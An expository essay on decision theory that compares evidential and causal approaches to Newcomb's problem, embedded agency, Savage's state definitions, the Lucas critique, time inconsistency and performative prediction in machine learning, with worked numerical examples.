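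Suppose the predictor threatens to show you what is in the opaque box unless you pay her £100,000. If you see the contents, you will take both boxes whatever they are, so you now expect only about £51,000. If you pay, you will take one box and expect £950,000 less the fee. Under evidential decision theory, you should therefore pay to stay ignorant, whereas a free forecast of fire could never have left the house owner worse off.

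The evidential side has a better answer to the smoking case. If the gene works by causing a desire to smoke, the smoker can notice the desire before she decides. Suppose she does, and this raises her probability of cancer to 0.8. Smoking then gives her no further evidence of the gene, so the probability of cancer is 0.8 whether or not she smokes. Jeffrey's formula now gives smoking −7 and not smoking −8, which agrees with the causal verdict. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the "tickle" of desire. Ellery Eells extended it to Newcomb's problem in the early 1980s, arguing that agents who know their own beliefs and desires already have all the evidence their choice could provide.

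According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of the tickle defence reply that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, or don't know how these produce their choices. Simon Huttegger, who developed the defence further in 2023, accepts that the two theories can still disagree if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. A predictor who has scanned your brain may well know more. So the defence works for many realistic cases, but it doesn't settle Newcomb's problem.

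Causal decision theory also has difficult cases. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Arif Ahmed described one in 2013 in which the theory violates the principles that motivated it, and the only way to avoid this implies that free choice is incompatible with determinism. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, accepts that Newcomb cases support the causal theory and that Ahmed's cases support the evidential one, and concludes that a new account is needed.

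Broome suggests that Jeffrey's theory measures how good the news would be that you were going to take one box. You would be justifiably pleased to learn this, but it doesn't follow that you should take one box. This seems a sensible way to keep Jeffrey's theory as an account of value, though it gives up his claim to have a theory of decision.

### Probabilities for one's own acts

Jeffrey's conditional probabilities have P(A) in the denominator, so the agent needs a probability for each act it is considering. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision theory should contain no such probabilities. Isaac Levi agreed, and held that deliberation crowds out prediction, meaning that an agent who is still deciding what to do has no degree of belief about what it will do.

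Bets can't measure these beliefs, just as the manager's bets couldn't show how likely she thought her employee's promotion was. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares a bet on one's own act to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it measures, and concludes that one should stop using bets to measure these probabilities rather than deny that they exist.

Joyce replied to Levi in 2002 that causal decision theory doesn't need probabilities for acts, but that a deliberating agent may have them. He later added that agents who regard themselves as free need not base these probabilities only on their past behaviour, because deciding to act is new evidence that they will. A smoker who has failed to quit ten times can therefore expect to succeed once she has decided to, though her record still seems relevant to how long the decision will last.

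Under a ban on such probabilities, the evidential theory could still evaluate acts. The desirability of arming is −10 whether the nation thinks its chance of arming is 0.01 or 0.99, so the theory could take the conditional probabilities as basic and never mention P(A). It could no longer assign a desirability to war, because that desirability depends on how likely the nation is to arm.

Causal decision theory can be more sensitive to these probabilities. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, you may take one of three boxes, whose contents depend on what a reliable predictor expected you to take:

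| | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If you think the three predictions equally likely, red is best, at about £103. But as you lean towards red, you become more confident that she predicted red, which makes green better. If you leaned towards green instead, the transparent box would soon look best. Someone who keeps shifting gradually towards whichever box looks best will end up two-thirds inclined to take red and one-third inclined to take green, with both worth £110. This process requires you to have beliefs about your own choice.

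### Agents inside the world they reason about

An agent that is part of the world it reasons about can treat its own acts as facts to find out. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast two characters in *Embedded Agency*. Alexei plays a video game from the outside, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to results and never has to think about himself. Emmy is inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is smaller than it, made of the same material, and may share it with copies of herself. They call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and find that the leading theories of rational agency assume agents of this kind. Savage's cook is dualistic in this sense, because she has no beliefs about her own acts.

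If Emmy knows herself well enough, she may be certain that she won't perform some act A. Then P(A) is 0 and P(S | A) is 0/0, so Jeffrey's formula leaves the value of A undefined. Reasoning by proof instead of probability can lead to a worse result. Suppose a program must take either $5 or $10 and keeps whatever it takes. It searches for a proof that taking $5 leads to more money than taking $10. If it finds one, it takes $5, and otherwise it takes $10.

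If there were a proof of the sentence "if the program takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0", the program would find it and take $5. The first half of the sentence would then be true. The second half would also be true, because the program would not take $10, and in ordinary logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. The program can therefore prove that if the sentence has a proof, it is true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, whenever one can prove this about a sentence, one can prove the sentence itself. Given enough time, the program therefore finds the proof and takes $5.

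A causal theorist will say that the program should instead work out what would happen if it took $10. But the program's code determines its output, so it is mathematically impossible for it to take $10, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that most accounts of such hypotheticals don't cover impossible suppositions.

In 2025, proponents of subjective naturalism argued that the Jeffrey-Bolker framework suits embedded agents better than Savage's. They want a framework to be rich, meaning that it covers every proposition the agent can consider, including propositions about itself, and austere, meaning that it leaves out whatever the agent thinks impossible. In Savage's framework, "I choose this act" isn't an event, and the agent has to rank acts that it thinks nobody could perform. Jeffrey's framework avoids both problems and works with either an evidential or a causal rule for choosing.

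The two requirements conflict when an agent is certain what it will do. Bolker's averaging axiom doesn't allow a possible proposition to have probability 0, so an agent certain that it will take $10 has to drop "I take $5" from its ranking. Dropping it satisfies austerity, but the agent then can't explain why $10 was the better choice. The agent could stay slightly uncertain about its act until it has acted, but the framework doesn't specify how it should estimate the consequences of the unlikely act. Proponents of subjective naturalism accept that the framework doesn't solve every problem of embedded agency.

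### Whether a decision changes anything

A small minority go further and deny that decisions ever change the world. *Decisions are not about changing the world*, a blog post from 2018, compares a person making a choice to a passenger turning a fake steering wheel. On this view, physics determines what we do, at least probabilistically, and what feels like choosing is learning which possible world we live in. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor then becomes trivial, because there is no possible world in which someone takes both boxes and finds the million.

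Jeffrey's framework makes this view more plausible than it sounds. If the house owner thinks she is equally likely to replace the wiring or leave it, her probability of fire is 0.125. Deciding to replace the wiring lowers this to 0.05, and deciding to leave it raises the probability to 0.20. The average is still 0.125, as it would be if she were learning from evidence. Averaging distinguished the forecast from the new wiring earlier only because the starting probability was for a house that would keep its old wiring.

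The smoking case is a better test. According to the post, it makes no difference whether a lesion causes both the desire to smoke and the cancer, or one of these causes the other, unless someone can alter the correlation between them. Suppose half the population smokes, and 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers get cancer. If a lesion causes both, a complete ban on smoking will still leave half the population with cancer. If smoking causes the difference, the ban will reduce the cancer rate to 20%. Someone who learns only which world is actual still needs to know which of these results a ban would have.

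A defender can add worlds with a ban to the list, but to assign them probabilities she must already have a view about whether smoking causes cancer. Determinism doesn't remove the need for a causal view either. An engineer can check whether a thermostat works by comparing the room's temperature with it on and with it off, even though a thermostat has no free will.

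## Redefining the states so that no act affects them, from 1970

Jeffrey made the probability of a fire depend on what the owner does. A defender of Savage can reach the same verdict on the wiring without doing so, by treating the fire as part of the consequence instead of as a state. The state can then be whatever determines, together with the owner's choice, whether the house burns.

Machina works this out for an owner who is deciding whether to install a lightning rod:

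| | Big strike | Small strike | No strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rod | House burns, owner paid for rod | House stands, owner paid for rod | House stands, owner paid for rod |
| No rod | House burns | House burns | House stands |

The rod affects whether the house burns but not how hard lightning strikes, so the same probabilities apply to both rows. Neither row dominates the other, because the rod wastes money if there is a big strike or no strike but saves the house if there is a small one.

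### A state for every pattern of results

House fires rarely have a single cause as easy to measure as lightning, but a more general method needs no physical description of the cause. It defines a state as a function that assigns to each act the consequence that act would have. *States of nature and the nature of states* (Karni, 2017) takes this approach from a 1970 book by Peter Fishburn and from later work by David Schmeidler with Peter Wakker (1987) and with Karni (1991). Schipper also finds it in a 1976 working paper by Gibbard and Harper, who attributed it to Jeffrey.

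On this definition, two conditions of the world count as one state if every act has the same result in both. Lightning can have any number of strengths, but Machina's table needs only three columns. For the wiring there are two acts, each of which can leave the house burnt or standing, so there are four states:

| | Burns either way | Burns only without the precaution | Burns only with the precaution | Burns neither way |
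|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −5 | 95 | −5 | 95 |
| Do not pay | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.80 |

Paying has an expected value of 0.05 × (−5) + 0.95 × 95 = 90, and not paying has an expected value of 0.20 × 0 + 0.80 × 100 = 80. These are the right values, and both now come from one fixed set of probabilities. Paying was 5 worse than not paying in every column of the original fire table, but here it is 95 better in the column where the precaution saves the house, which has a probability of 0.15.

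One can always describe the states so that no act affects them. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 is drawn at random at the start of the year, with every value equally likely. With new wiring the house burns if the number is below 0.05, and with old wiring it burns if the number is below 0.20. The wiring doesn't affect the number, so the number can serve as the state. This method works for any list of acts and any probabilities that depend on them. It is the best defence of Savage against the charge that his theory ignores the influence of acts on states. His requirement that acts not affect the state restricts how one describes a problem, but it doesn't exclude any problem in which the agent can say how likely each act is to lead to each result.

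Lewis's dependency hypotheses are nearly the same kind of state, but they can specify chances instead of definite results. This difference matters because states that specify definite results require the owner to have beliefs that no record of fires could support.

### What fire records leave open

The 0 in the table is an assumption. New wiring might also start a few fires that the old wiring would not have started, for instance if the electrician leaves a connection loose. Let x be the probability that the house burns only with the precaution. If the chance of fire is still to be 0.05 with the precaution and 0.20 without it, the other three probabilities must be 0.05 − x, 0.15 + x and 0.80 − x. Any x from 0 to 0.05 will do:

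| x | Burns either way | Burns only without | Burns only with | Burns neither way | Value of paying | Value of not paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.80 | 90 | 80 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 90 | 80 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 90 | 80 |

The row for x = 0 applies if one random number is drawn for the house, and the row for x = 0.04 applies if two unrelated random numbers are drawn, one for each kind of wiring.

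A trial that rewired a million houses chosen at random and left another million alone would measure the two fire rates very precisely, but it could not distinguish between the rows of this table, since no house is in both groups. An owner who only has to decide whether to pay can ignore x. But x would matter if she paid, the house burnt down anyway, and she wanted to know whether to blame the electrician. If x is 0, the house would have burnt in any case, whereas if x is 0.05, it would have survived with the old wiring. An investigator who traces the fire to a loose connection can help to settle the question, but this requires knowing how fires start as well as how often.

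### Whole plans as acts

The method also covers decisions over time. The act is then a whole policy, and the state consists of the starting point, any unknown facts about how the system works, and every later chance event.

In the two-year dry-brush problem, each year is one of three kinds. The house burns whatever the owner does (probability 0.05), it burns only if the brush is tall and the owner leaves it standing (0.15), or it doesn't burn (0.80). Between the two years, cleared brush either would or would not grow back, with equal probability. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 states, and no policy changes the probability of any of them.

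In one state, tall brush is dangerous in both years and cleared brush would grow back. The probability of this state is 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.15, or about 0.011. An owner who does nothing loses the house and scores 0, while one who clears the brush whenever it is tall scores 90. If neither year would bring a fire and the brush would grow back, doing nothing scores 100 and clearing scores 90. Averaged over all 18 states, doing nothing scores 64 and clearing scores about 83, as before. The height of the brush in the second spring was part of the state in Bellman's equation, but now the policy and the state determine it together.

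Experiments fit into the same scheme. The operator who adjusts her machine on Monday to learn how strongly it responds is uncertain about the strength of the response and the noise on each day. She can't influence any of these, so they make up a state in Savage's sense. One of her acts is "adjust by 2 on Monday, then on Tuesday cancel the error exactly if Monday's result revealed the strength, and otherwise adjust by −8". As before, its expected loss is 15, against 20 for the best act that leaves the machine alone on Monday. An agent who changes the world and learns from the result can therefore still be maximising expected utility over a fixed state.

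But such an agent has to evaluate its whole policy in advance. *Making decisions in large worlds* recalls that Savage used two proverbs to mark the limits of his theory. You can always "look before you leap" in a small world, but in a large world you sometimes have to "cross that bridge when you come to it". The paper argues that Savage considered his theory valid only in small worlds. The brush problem is a small world because the owner can list everything that might happen over two years, which someone planning a career or a war usually can't do.

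### How many states there are

If each state is a function from acts to consequences, n acts and m consequences give mⁿ states. Ten acts that can each succeed or fail give 1,024 states, and the agent has to rank 2¹⁰²⁴ functions from those states to consequences, which is more than 10³⁰⁸. The brush problem has only 18 states because they list chance events instead of the result of every possible policy.

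Beliefs about what is possible can shorten the list of states considerably. Karni does this for Savage's omelet. The cook can inspect the egg in the bowl, inspect it in a saucer, or throw it away without inspecting it. Karni drops Savage's consequence "one good egg destroyed", because someone who throws an egg away unbroken can't tell whether it was good. The remaining five consequences and the three acts would give 5³ = 125 states. But each kind of inspection can have only two of the five consequences, and throwing the egg away has only one, so 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 states remain. In two of these, the bowl and the saucer would give opposite results for the same egg. A cook who thinks that inspection never errs gives both of them a probability of 0 and is left with Savage's two states, "good" and "rotten". Karni considers it an advantage that the cook decides whether inspection can err, which in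 Savage's table is already decided by whoever drew up the columns.

The states also depend on the list of acts, so they change when the agent thinks of a new act. If the house owner considers installing sprinklers, each of the four states splits in two, according to whether the house would burn with sprinklers. If the owner instead discovers a new consequence, such as a house surviving a fire but being unfit to live in, the original two acts give 3² = 9 states, five of which are completely new. Karni values this flexibility because it lets theorists model discovery, but it also means that the owner's old probabilities covered only part of what could happen. Dietrich gives the example of a social planner who chooses a site for a nuclear power plant on his island without foreseeing a tsunami. Redefining the states can't help him until he thinks of the tsunami.

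Four states are also too few for Savage's theorem. Dietrich points out that the axioms imply infinitely many states, although they allow as few as two outcomes. The extra states usually come from adding something irrelevant to the description, such as the results of an endless series of coin tosses. The owner then has to rank infinitely many acts too.

### Acts that contradict their states

Many of the additional acts assign to a state a consequence that the state itself rules out. Schipper calls such acts incoherent. If we ignore the cost of the precaution, the only consequences are a burnt house and a standing one, so there are 2⁴ = 16 functions from the four states to these consequences. One of them assigns a standing house to every state, including the one in which the house burns whatever the owner does.

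His own example concerns a person who may or may not own a firm that may or may not yield $100. In it, 12 of the 16 acts are incoherent, including both constant acts, which Savage needs in order to say that one consequence is better than another. Aumann had complained of acts like "sunshine if it rains, and rain otherwise" in the letter about the man whose wife needs an operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* reports that some consider nonsensical acts the main problem with Savage's result, and cites Joyce as an example.

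Schipper considers three ways to deal with them and finds fault with each. One is to keep only the states in which every consequence results from some act. All acts are then coherent, but in the house example this removes "burns either way" and "burns neither way", which have a combined probability of 0.85 in the original table. An owner who reasoned only about the remaining states would conclude that the precaution was certain to save the house.

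One could instead keep all the states and ask the owner to rank only the coherent acts. For the house there are four: rewiring, not rewiring, and two in which someone who knew the state would choose the wiring either to save the house whenever possible or to burn it whenever possible. Her ranking could show whether she thinks the house is more likely to burn only without rewiring than only with it. It could show nothing about the other two states, because in each of them all four acts have the same result.

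Under expected utility, this gap makes no difference to what she should do. It can make a difference to an agent who assumes the worst. Schipper's example has two acts and three states, the last of which costs the agent 36 whichever act it chooses:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act a | 132 | 0 | −36 |
| Act b | 36 | 60 | −36 |

The agent is unsure whether the probabilities are 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3 or 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The lowest expected value is 24 for a and 20 for b, so the agent chooses a. If the agent leaves out the third state and rescales the other probabilities, the lowest values become 44 and 48, and it chooses b. So a state in which both acts have the same outcome can affect which act the agent chooses.

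The remaining option is to accept incoherent acts, as Savage did. In his reply to Aumann, he wrote that he could imagine the wife dying in the medical sense and still being "restored in good health to her husband". He admitted that it might seem grotesque to say, as his theory required, that he would not mind being hanged if it did not damage his health or reputation. Schipper adds that people sign contradictory contracts, and some of these end up in court. But he doubts that anyone knows how to run an experiment that offers a choice between such acts, or how to interpret the result.

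### Bets that nobody can settle

An act can be coherent and still be impossible to offer as a bet, because no one could ever establish that the bet had won. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a house is one that would burn without rewiring but not with it. If the owner rewires and the house stands, it might have stood anyway. If she doesn't rewire and it burns, it might have burnt even with rewiring. The ticket has clearly lost if she rewires and the house burns, or if she doesn't and it stands.

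In *States and Contingencies* (2020), Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues distinguish states, which resolve all uncertainty, from contingencies, which need not. But one can observe, at least in principle, how a person ranks functions from contingencies to outcomes. In simple situations, states and contingencies coincide. In harder ones, the analyst has to give up either states that resolve all uncertainty or the ability to observe preferences. An earlier version of the paper, *States and Eventualities* (2018), adds that Savage's approach implicitly assumes that observing preferences does not affect the state.

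Lightning would make a good contingency because people can measure a strike and settle bets on it, and no bet changes it. However, two strikes of equal strength might burn one unprotected house and spare another. There is no obvious equivalent for the wiring. "Fire" is easy to observe, but a bet on it can change how careful the owner is. She can't influence whether the house is one that "burns only without the precaution", but nobody can observe that state. Redefining the states is therefore easy where people can measure the outside cause that combines with the act, and much harder where the states are only lists of what would have happened.

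Karni thinks critics exaggerate the difficulty, because measuring beliefs doesn't require the impossible acts. In a race between two horses, Incumbent and Challenger, the only basic act is running the race, and the states are a win for either horse or a dead heat. The constant act "Incumbent wins in every state" amounts to a race that Challenger can't win, which no bookmaker could offer. But a ticket that pays money if Incumbent wins is an ordinary bet, and the prices of such tickets are enough to reveal the bettor's probabilities.

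This answers the objection for horse races, where the bettor has no influence and nobody needed to redefine the states. Karni accepts that the uncertainty can't be completely resolved when there are two or more basic acts. A patient who has an operation at Johns Hopkins University Hospital can't find out how it would have gone at the Mayo Clinic. He learns only that the true state is one of those in which the operation at Johns Hopkins has the result he got.

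Karni goes further in the case of the sick wife. He asks the husband to suppose that she receives an imaginary treatment that is certain to save her. The husband then compares a ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads with one that pays $100 if the operation would have succeeded. His wife lives in either case, so money is worth the same to him whichever ticket wins. If he is indifferent between the tickets, he gives the operation an even chance of success. This separates his belief from the value he puts on money, as Savage wanted. But if the treatment rules out the operation, nobody could settle the second ticket, and Karni concedes that the comparison is then inherently hypothetical. He relies on Savage's view that one may ask people what they would do, a method Savage thought just right for a theory that people use to check the consistency of their own decisions.

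That is a reasonable defence for someone who uses the theory in this way. It is less help to an observer who wants to infer beliefs from choices alone, and who must also guess which states the agent has in mind. Schipper shows how much can depend on the guess, using Ellsberg's single urn of red, blue and yellow balls. Each of the four bets pays $100 or nothing, so there are 2⁴ = 16 states instead of three. Suppose a subject expects 30 balls of each colour but suspects that the experimenter has slipped in one brown ball. If it were drawn, the bets on red and on "blue or yellow" would pay, and the other two would not. She values the bets on red and blue at about $34 and $33, and the bets on "red or yellow" and "blue or yellow" at about $66 and $67. She therefore makes the choices that seemed to violate P2, while maximising expected utility with ordinary probabilities.

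It may not matter for predicting choices that no one ever observes the true state. Machina argues that a decision depends only on what the person believes beforehand, so learning the true state afterwards helps an observer predict only later decisions. But a bet on a state that no one observes can never pay out, so its holder has no reason to value it.

Bets can still reveal part of what the owner believes. Suppose everyone can see that she has rewired the house, and she can do nothing more to affect the risk. If she values every dollar equally, her price for a ticket that pays $100 in a fire is $5. If she had visibly kept the old wiring, it would have been $20. These prices reveal her probability of fire given each act. Jeffrey's formula uses these probabilities, which the new states were meant to replace. The prices are enough to show that she should pay for the precaution, but they don't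 show how she divides her belief among the four states, because every value of x from 0 to 0.05 leads to the same two prices.

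## Policies, forecasts and markets that change what they are about, from 1976

The effect of a government policy depends partly on what people expect the government to do later, whereas new wiring lowers the risk of fire whatever anyone expects the owner to do next year. For example, a firm that expects a tax break next year may put off buying a machine today. Governments, forecasters and betting exchanges can therefore change the behaviour they are trying to predict, sometimes just by publishing a number.

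### The Lucas critique

By the early 1970s, economists routinely evaluated policies with large statistical models. They used past data to estimate relationships such as how much households spend out of their income and how much firms invest at a given tax rate. Then they fed alternative policies into the equations and compared the results. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas objected that these equations describe decisions people made under the old policy, which made sense given what they expected at the time. A new policy changes what people expect, so it also changes the equations.

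One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Suppose that a machine costs 100, that capital costs 14% a year and that the machine loses 15% of its value each year, which are the rates Lucas uses. If we ignore taxes on profits, holding the machine for a year costs 100 × 1.14 − 85 = 29. A credit of 10% changes this cost by an amount that depends on what firms expect next year:

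| Situation | Price plus cost of capital | Value next year | Cost of holding for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit, and none expected | 114 | 85 | 29 |
| Permanent credit | 102.6 | 76.5 | 26.1 |
| Credit this year only | 102.6 | 85 | 17.6 |
| No credit now, 20% chance of one next year | 114 | 83.3 | 30.7 |

A permanent credit lowers the cost by only 2.9, because it also lowers the value of a used machine next year. If the credit instead always lasts one year and then stays off for five years on average, switching it on lowers the cost from 30.7 to 17.6, a drop 4.5 times as large. In Lucas's model, investment responds in proportion to the change in this cost, so economists who treated every credit as permanent would underestimate the effect of this temporary one by the same factor. For a credit that almost always returns after one year off, the factor is about 7.

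Lucas's most influential example is inflation. In many countries, output was higher and unemployment lower in years of high inflation, a pattern called the Phillips curve. Some economists concluded that a government could permanently raise output by keeping inflation permanently higher. In Lucas's model, sellers see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When all prices rise unexpectedly, each seller partly mistakes this for higher demand for its own product and produces more. Suppose that people expect 2% inflation and that output rises by half a point for each point of inflation above that. An equation fitted to past data would then imply that 6% inflation raises output by 2 points, but the gain disappears once sellers expect 6%. The slope of the curve also changes when the general price level becomes more variable. If unexpected changes in the general price level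 are as variable as changes in relative prices, sellers attribute half of any unexpected price change to their own market. If the variance of the general price level quadruples, they attribute only a fifth, and output responds correspondingly less.

The mistake is to treat the public's habits as part of a fixed state that the policy acts on. Lucas's remedy is to compare rules for setting policy instead of one-off actions, and to estimate how people's behaviour depends on the rule. That dependence can then be treated as fixed, as the strength of the lightning was for the owner choosing a lightning rod, but it is harder to measure because a government usually has data from only the few rules it has tried.

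Lucas accepted that the existing models forecast well a few quarters ahead. Forecasters kept adjusting their equations in response to recent errors, so they could follow slow changes in behaviour without understanding those changes. This success was no evidence that the same equations could predict the effects of a new policy.

### How much the critique matters in practice

If Lucas was right, a large change in policy should cause a break in equations estimated from past data. The US Federal Reserve began to respond much more strongly to inflation around 1980, yet many tests found no break. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, looked for an explanation by simulating an economy in which people anticipate policy and the central bank changes its rule about as much as the Federal Reserve had. He then fitted a model without expectations to the simulated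 data. The critique was true in this economy by construction, but the fitted equations shifted so little that standard tests usually failed to detect the shift.

Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, argued that common tests can miss a real break in the equations because they assume that the random errors are equally large before and after the change in policy. The US economy became much less volatile after the early 1980s, which violates that assumption. When Lubik and Surico allowed for this, they found that the equations had shifted, in both simulated and actual US data.

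The disagreement continues. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, a survey from October 2026 (Vansteenberghe, 2026), sets Rudebusch's verdict against Jesper Lindé's 2001 finding that a popular test can't detect the problem in small samples. It also cites work by Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer, who found that some models with explicit expectations were less stable than models without them. This result counts more against the models economists built in response to Lucas than against his argument, since a model that specifies expectations badly can be worse than one that leaves them out.

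A successful policy can also hide the relationship it relies on. If a thermostat keeps a room at exactly 20 degrees, the boiler burns more fuel on cold days but the temperature never changes, so someone who compared fuel with temperature would find no connection. Vansteenberghe reports a similar argument by Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro about the Phillips curve. As central banks got better at stabilising inflation, the estimated curve became flatter, even if the underlying behaviour of firms had not changed. A central bank that concluded from the flat curve that inflation no longer responds to the economy, and stopped reacting to it, might find that inflation still does respond.

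Economists have since tried to say when old data can still be used, and one answer is when the policy change is small. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument by Eric Leeper and Tao Zha that the public may take a long time to notice a modest change, and behaves as before until it does. Lucas had rejected a general version of this idea because an openly temporary income tax surcharge changes spending habits at once, so the visibility of a change matters as well as its size.

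McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, argue that in a broad family of models, a researcher can work out what would happen under a different policy rule by knowing how the economy responds to surprise policy moves and to news of future moves. This requires that people care only about the expected path of, say, the interest rate, and not about the rule that produces it. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) describes a related result as limiting the scope of the critique without resolving it. That seems right, since a new rule may also change how people interpret the central bank's moves.

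### Plans that nobody has a reason to carry out

The governments Lucas described don't know how people will respond to their policies. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) showed that a government can choose a poor policy even if it knows exactly how people will respond and wants what the public wants.

Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain where nobody should build. If the government could convince people that it would never pay for flood defences there, nobody would build. But people know that once the houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them. So they build, and the government pays for the dams. Patents raise the same difficulty. Once someone has invented a drug, it is best to let everyone make it, but a government that always did so would soon have fewer new drugs.

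Their main example is inflation. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches expectations, and one percentage point lower for each point by which inflation exceeds them. The government wants to minimise the sum of inflation squared and four times unemployment.

| Inflation people expect | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 24 |
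| 2 | 0 | 7 | 28 |

The government's best choice is 2% inflation, whatever people expect. People work this out and expect 2%, so the loss is 24. If the government could bind itself to zero inflation and people believed it, the loss would be 20. Yet once they believed it, the government would do even better by breaking its promise. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the plan that was best in advance is no longer best when the time comes.

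The government is right that expectations are already fixed in the year it acts, like the money in Newcomb's boxes. But treating them as fixed in every year's decision is a mistake, because people form their expectations by predicting how the government decides. Bellman's method of working backwards from the end fails here for the same reason. It assumes that today's outcome depends only on present and past actions, but the public's behaviour today also depends on what it expects the government to do tomorrow.

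Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should follow simple rules that are hard to change, for example by having Congress set monetary and tax policy that takes effect after two years. They also said that control theory could not be made applicable to economic planning when people have rational expectations. That claim is too strong if it means that the mathematics of optimisation is useless, because a government able to commit itself can still compare rules and choose the best one. But it can't choose the best action each year and expect the best overall result. A binding rule may also prevent a sensible response to an unforeseen crisis, and Kydland and Prescott wanted an exception for emergencies. Lucas knew of no theoretical argument that rules always do better than a capable official with full discretion.

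They also simulated a government that repeatedly revises its policy as firms respond to it. In each round, economists estimate how firms invest, the government chooses the best tax credit given that estimate, and firms adjust to the new policy. In one simulation, the first two rounds improved performance, but it worsened after the third, and the process settled on a policy clearly worse than leaving the credit alone. In another, the process never settled, and each round made the economy fluctuate more.

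### Forecasts that change the outcome

In 2020, computer scientists began to study the same loop in machine learning. For example, a bank uses a model to predict defaults and charges the risky borrowers higher interest, which makes them more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) named the subject after "performative", the philosophical term for utterances that perform an act, such as "I apologise".

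Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the lowest average error on a fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace this distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution that results from using a model with parameters θ. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on a case z, its performative risk is its average error on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

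A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one produces. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all models, where each model is judged on the data it produces.

Suppose a bank publishes a forecast that house prices will rise by t per cent next year. There is an even chance that buyers ignore the forecast, in which case prices rise by 1%, and an even chance that they act on it, in which case prices rise by 1 + t per cent. The outcome then has mean 1 + t/2 and variance t²/4. The expected squared error is

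(1 + t/2 − t)² + t²/4 = 1 − t + t²/2.

If the bank begins with a forecast of 0%, prices rise by 1%, so it forecasts 1% next time. Prices then rise by 1.5% on average, so it forecasts 1.5%, and its forecasts keep rising towards 2%.

| Forecast | Average outcome | Error from a wrong average | Error from unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
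| 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The stable forecast is 2. A bank that forecasts 2 and takes the resulting prices as given, as Savage's agent would, has no reason to change its forecast. The optimal forecast is 1, which halves the squared error. It is too low on average, but it reduces the effect of buyers' behaviour on prices, making them easier to predict. A bank that picks this forecast is changing the market to reduce its own error. Retraining happens to reach the optimum on its second forecast, then moves away from it because the data show that the forecast was too low.

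Neither forecast is necessarily good for anyone but the forecaster. If the public wants slow and steady price rises, the best number to publish is 0, because it guarantees a rise of exactly 1%. If a bank published 0 while privately predicting 1, its private prediction would be correct, though people would presumably stop believing what it published.

Loans show more clearly why low error is a questionable goal. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the chance of an outcome depends on a person's group and on the score the model assigns. Suppose two groups would default 70% and 30% of the time if everyone had a score of 50%, and raising a group's score by 10 percentage points raises its default rate by 2 points. The stable scores are 75% and 25%, which match the default rates they produce. The scores with the lowest squared error are about 83% and 17%, although the groups then default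 about 77% and 23% of the time. These exaggerated scores make outcomes easier to predict by pushing the default rates further apart, which harms the group already rated as risky.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most the distribution of outcomes can move per unit of change in the model. The curvature of the loss is at least γ, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. In the house price example, raising the forecast by one point moves half of the probability mass by one point, so ε is 0.5 and the distance to the stable forecast halves each time.

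If buyers who act on the forecast responded three times as strongly, ε would be 1.5, and the forecasts would go from 0 to 1, 2.5, 4.75 and keep growing without limit. Retraining can also cycle. Suppose all drivers avoid a road if an app predicts that at least half of them will use it, and all take it otherwise. With retraining, the forecast then alternates between a full road and an empty one, and is wrong every time. A constant forecast of one half is also always wrong, but it has the lowest possible squared error.

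Perdomo and colleagues also showed that stable and optimal models are close together if outcomes respond weakly enough to the model. Their bound on the distance can be loose. For house price forecasts between 0 and 2, it guarantees only that the two are within 3 points, when they are 1 point apart.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, reports that the optimal model is usually much harder to find than a stable one. A forecaster can check whether a model is stable by looking at the data it produces, but finding the optimum requires knowing how people would respond to models that nobody has used. The governments Lucas described lacked the same knowledge about untried policies. The survey also points out that, in the basic theory, people respond to each model as though it were the first. This is a serious limitation for an institution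 whose past forecasts affect whether people believe the next one.

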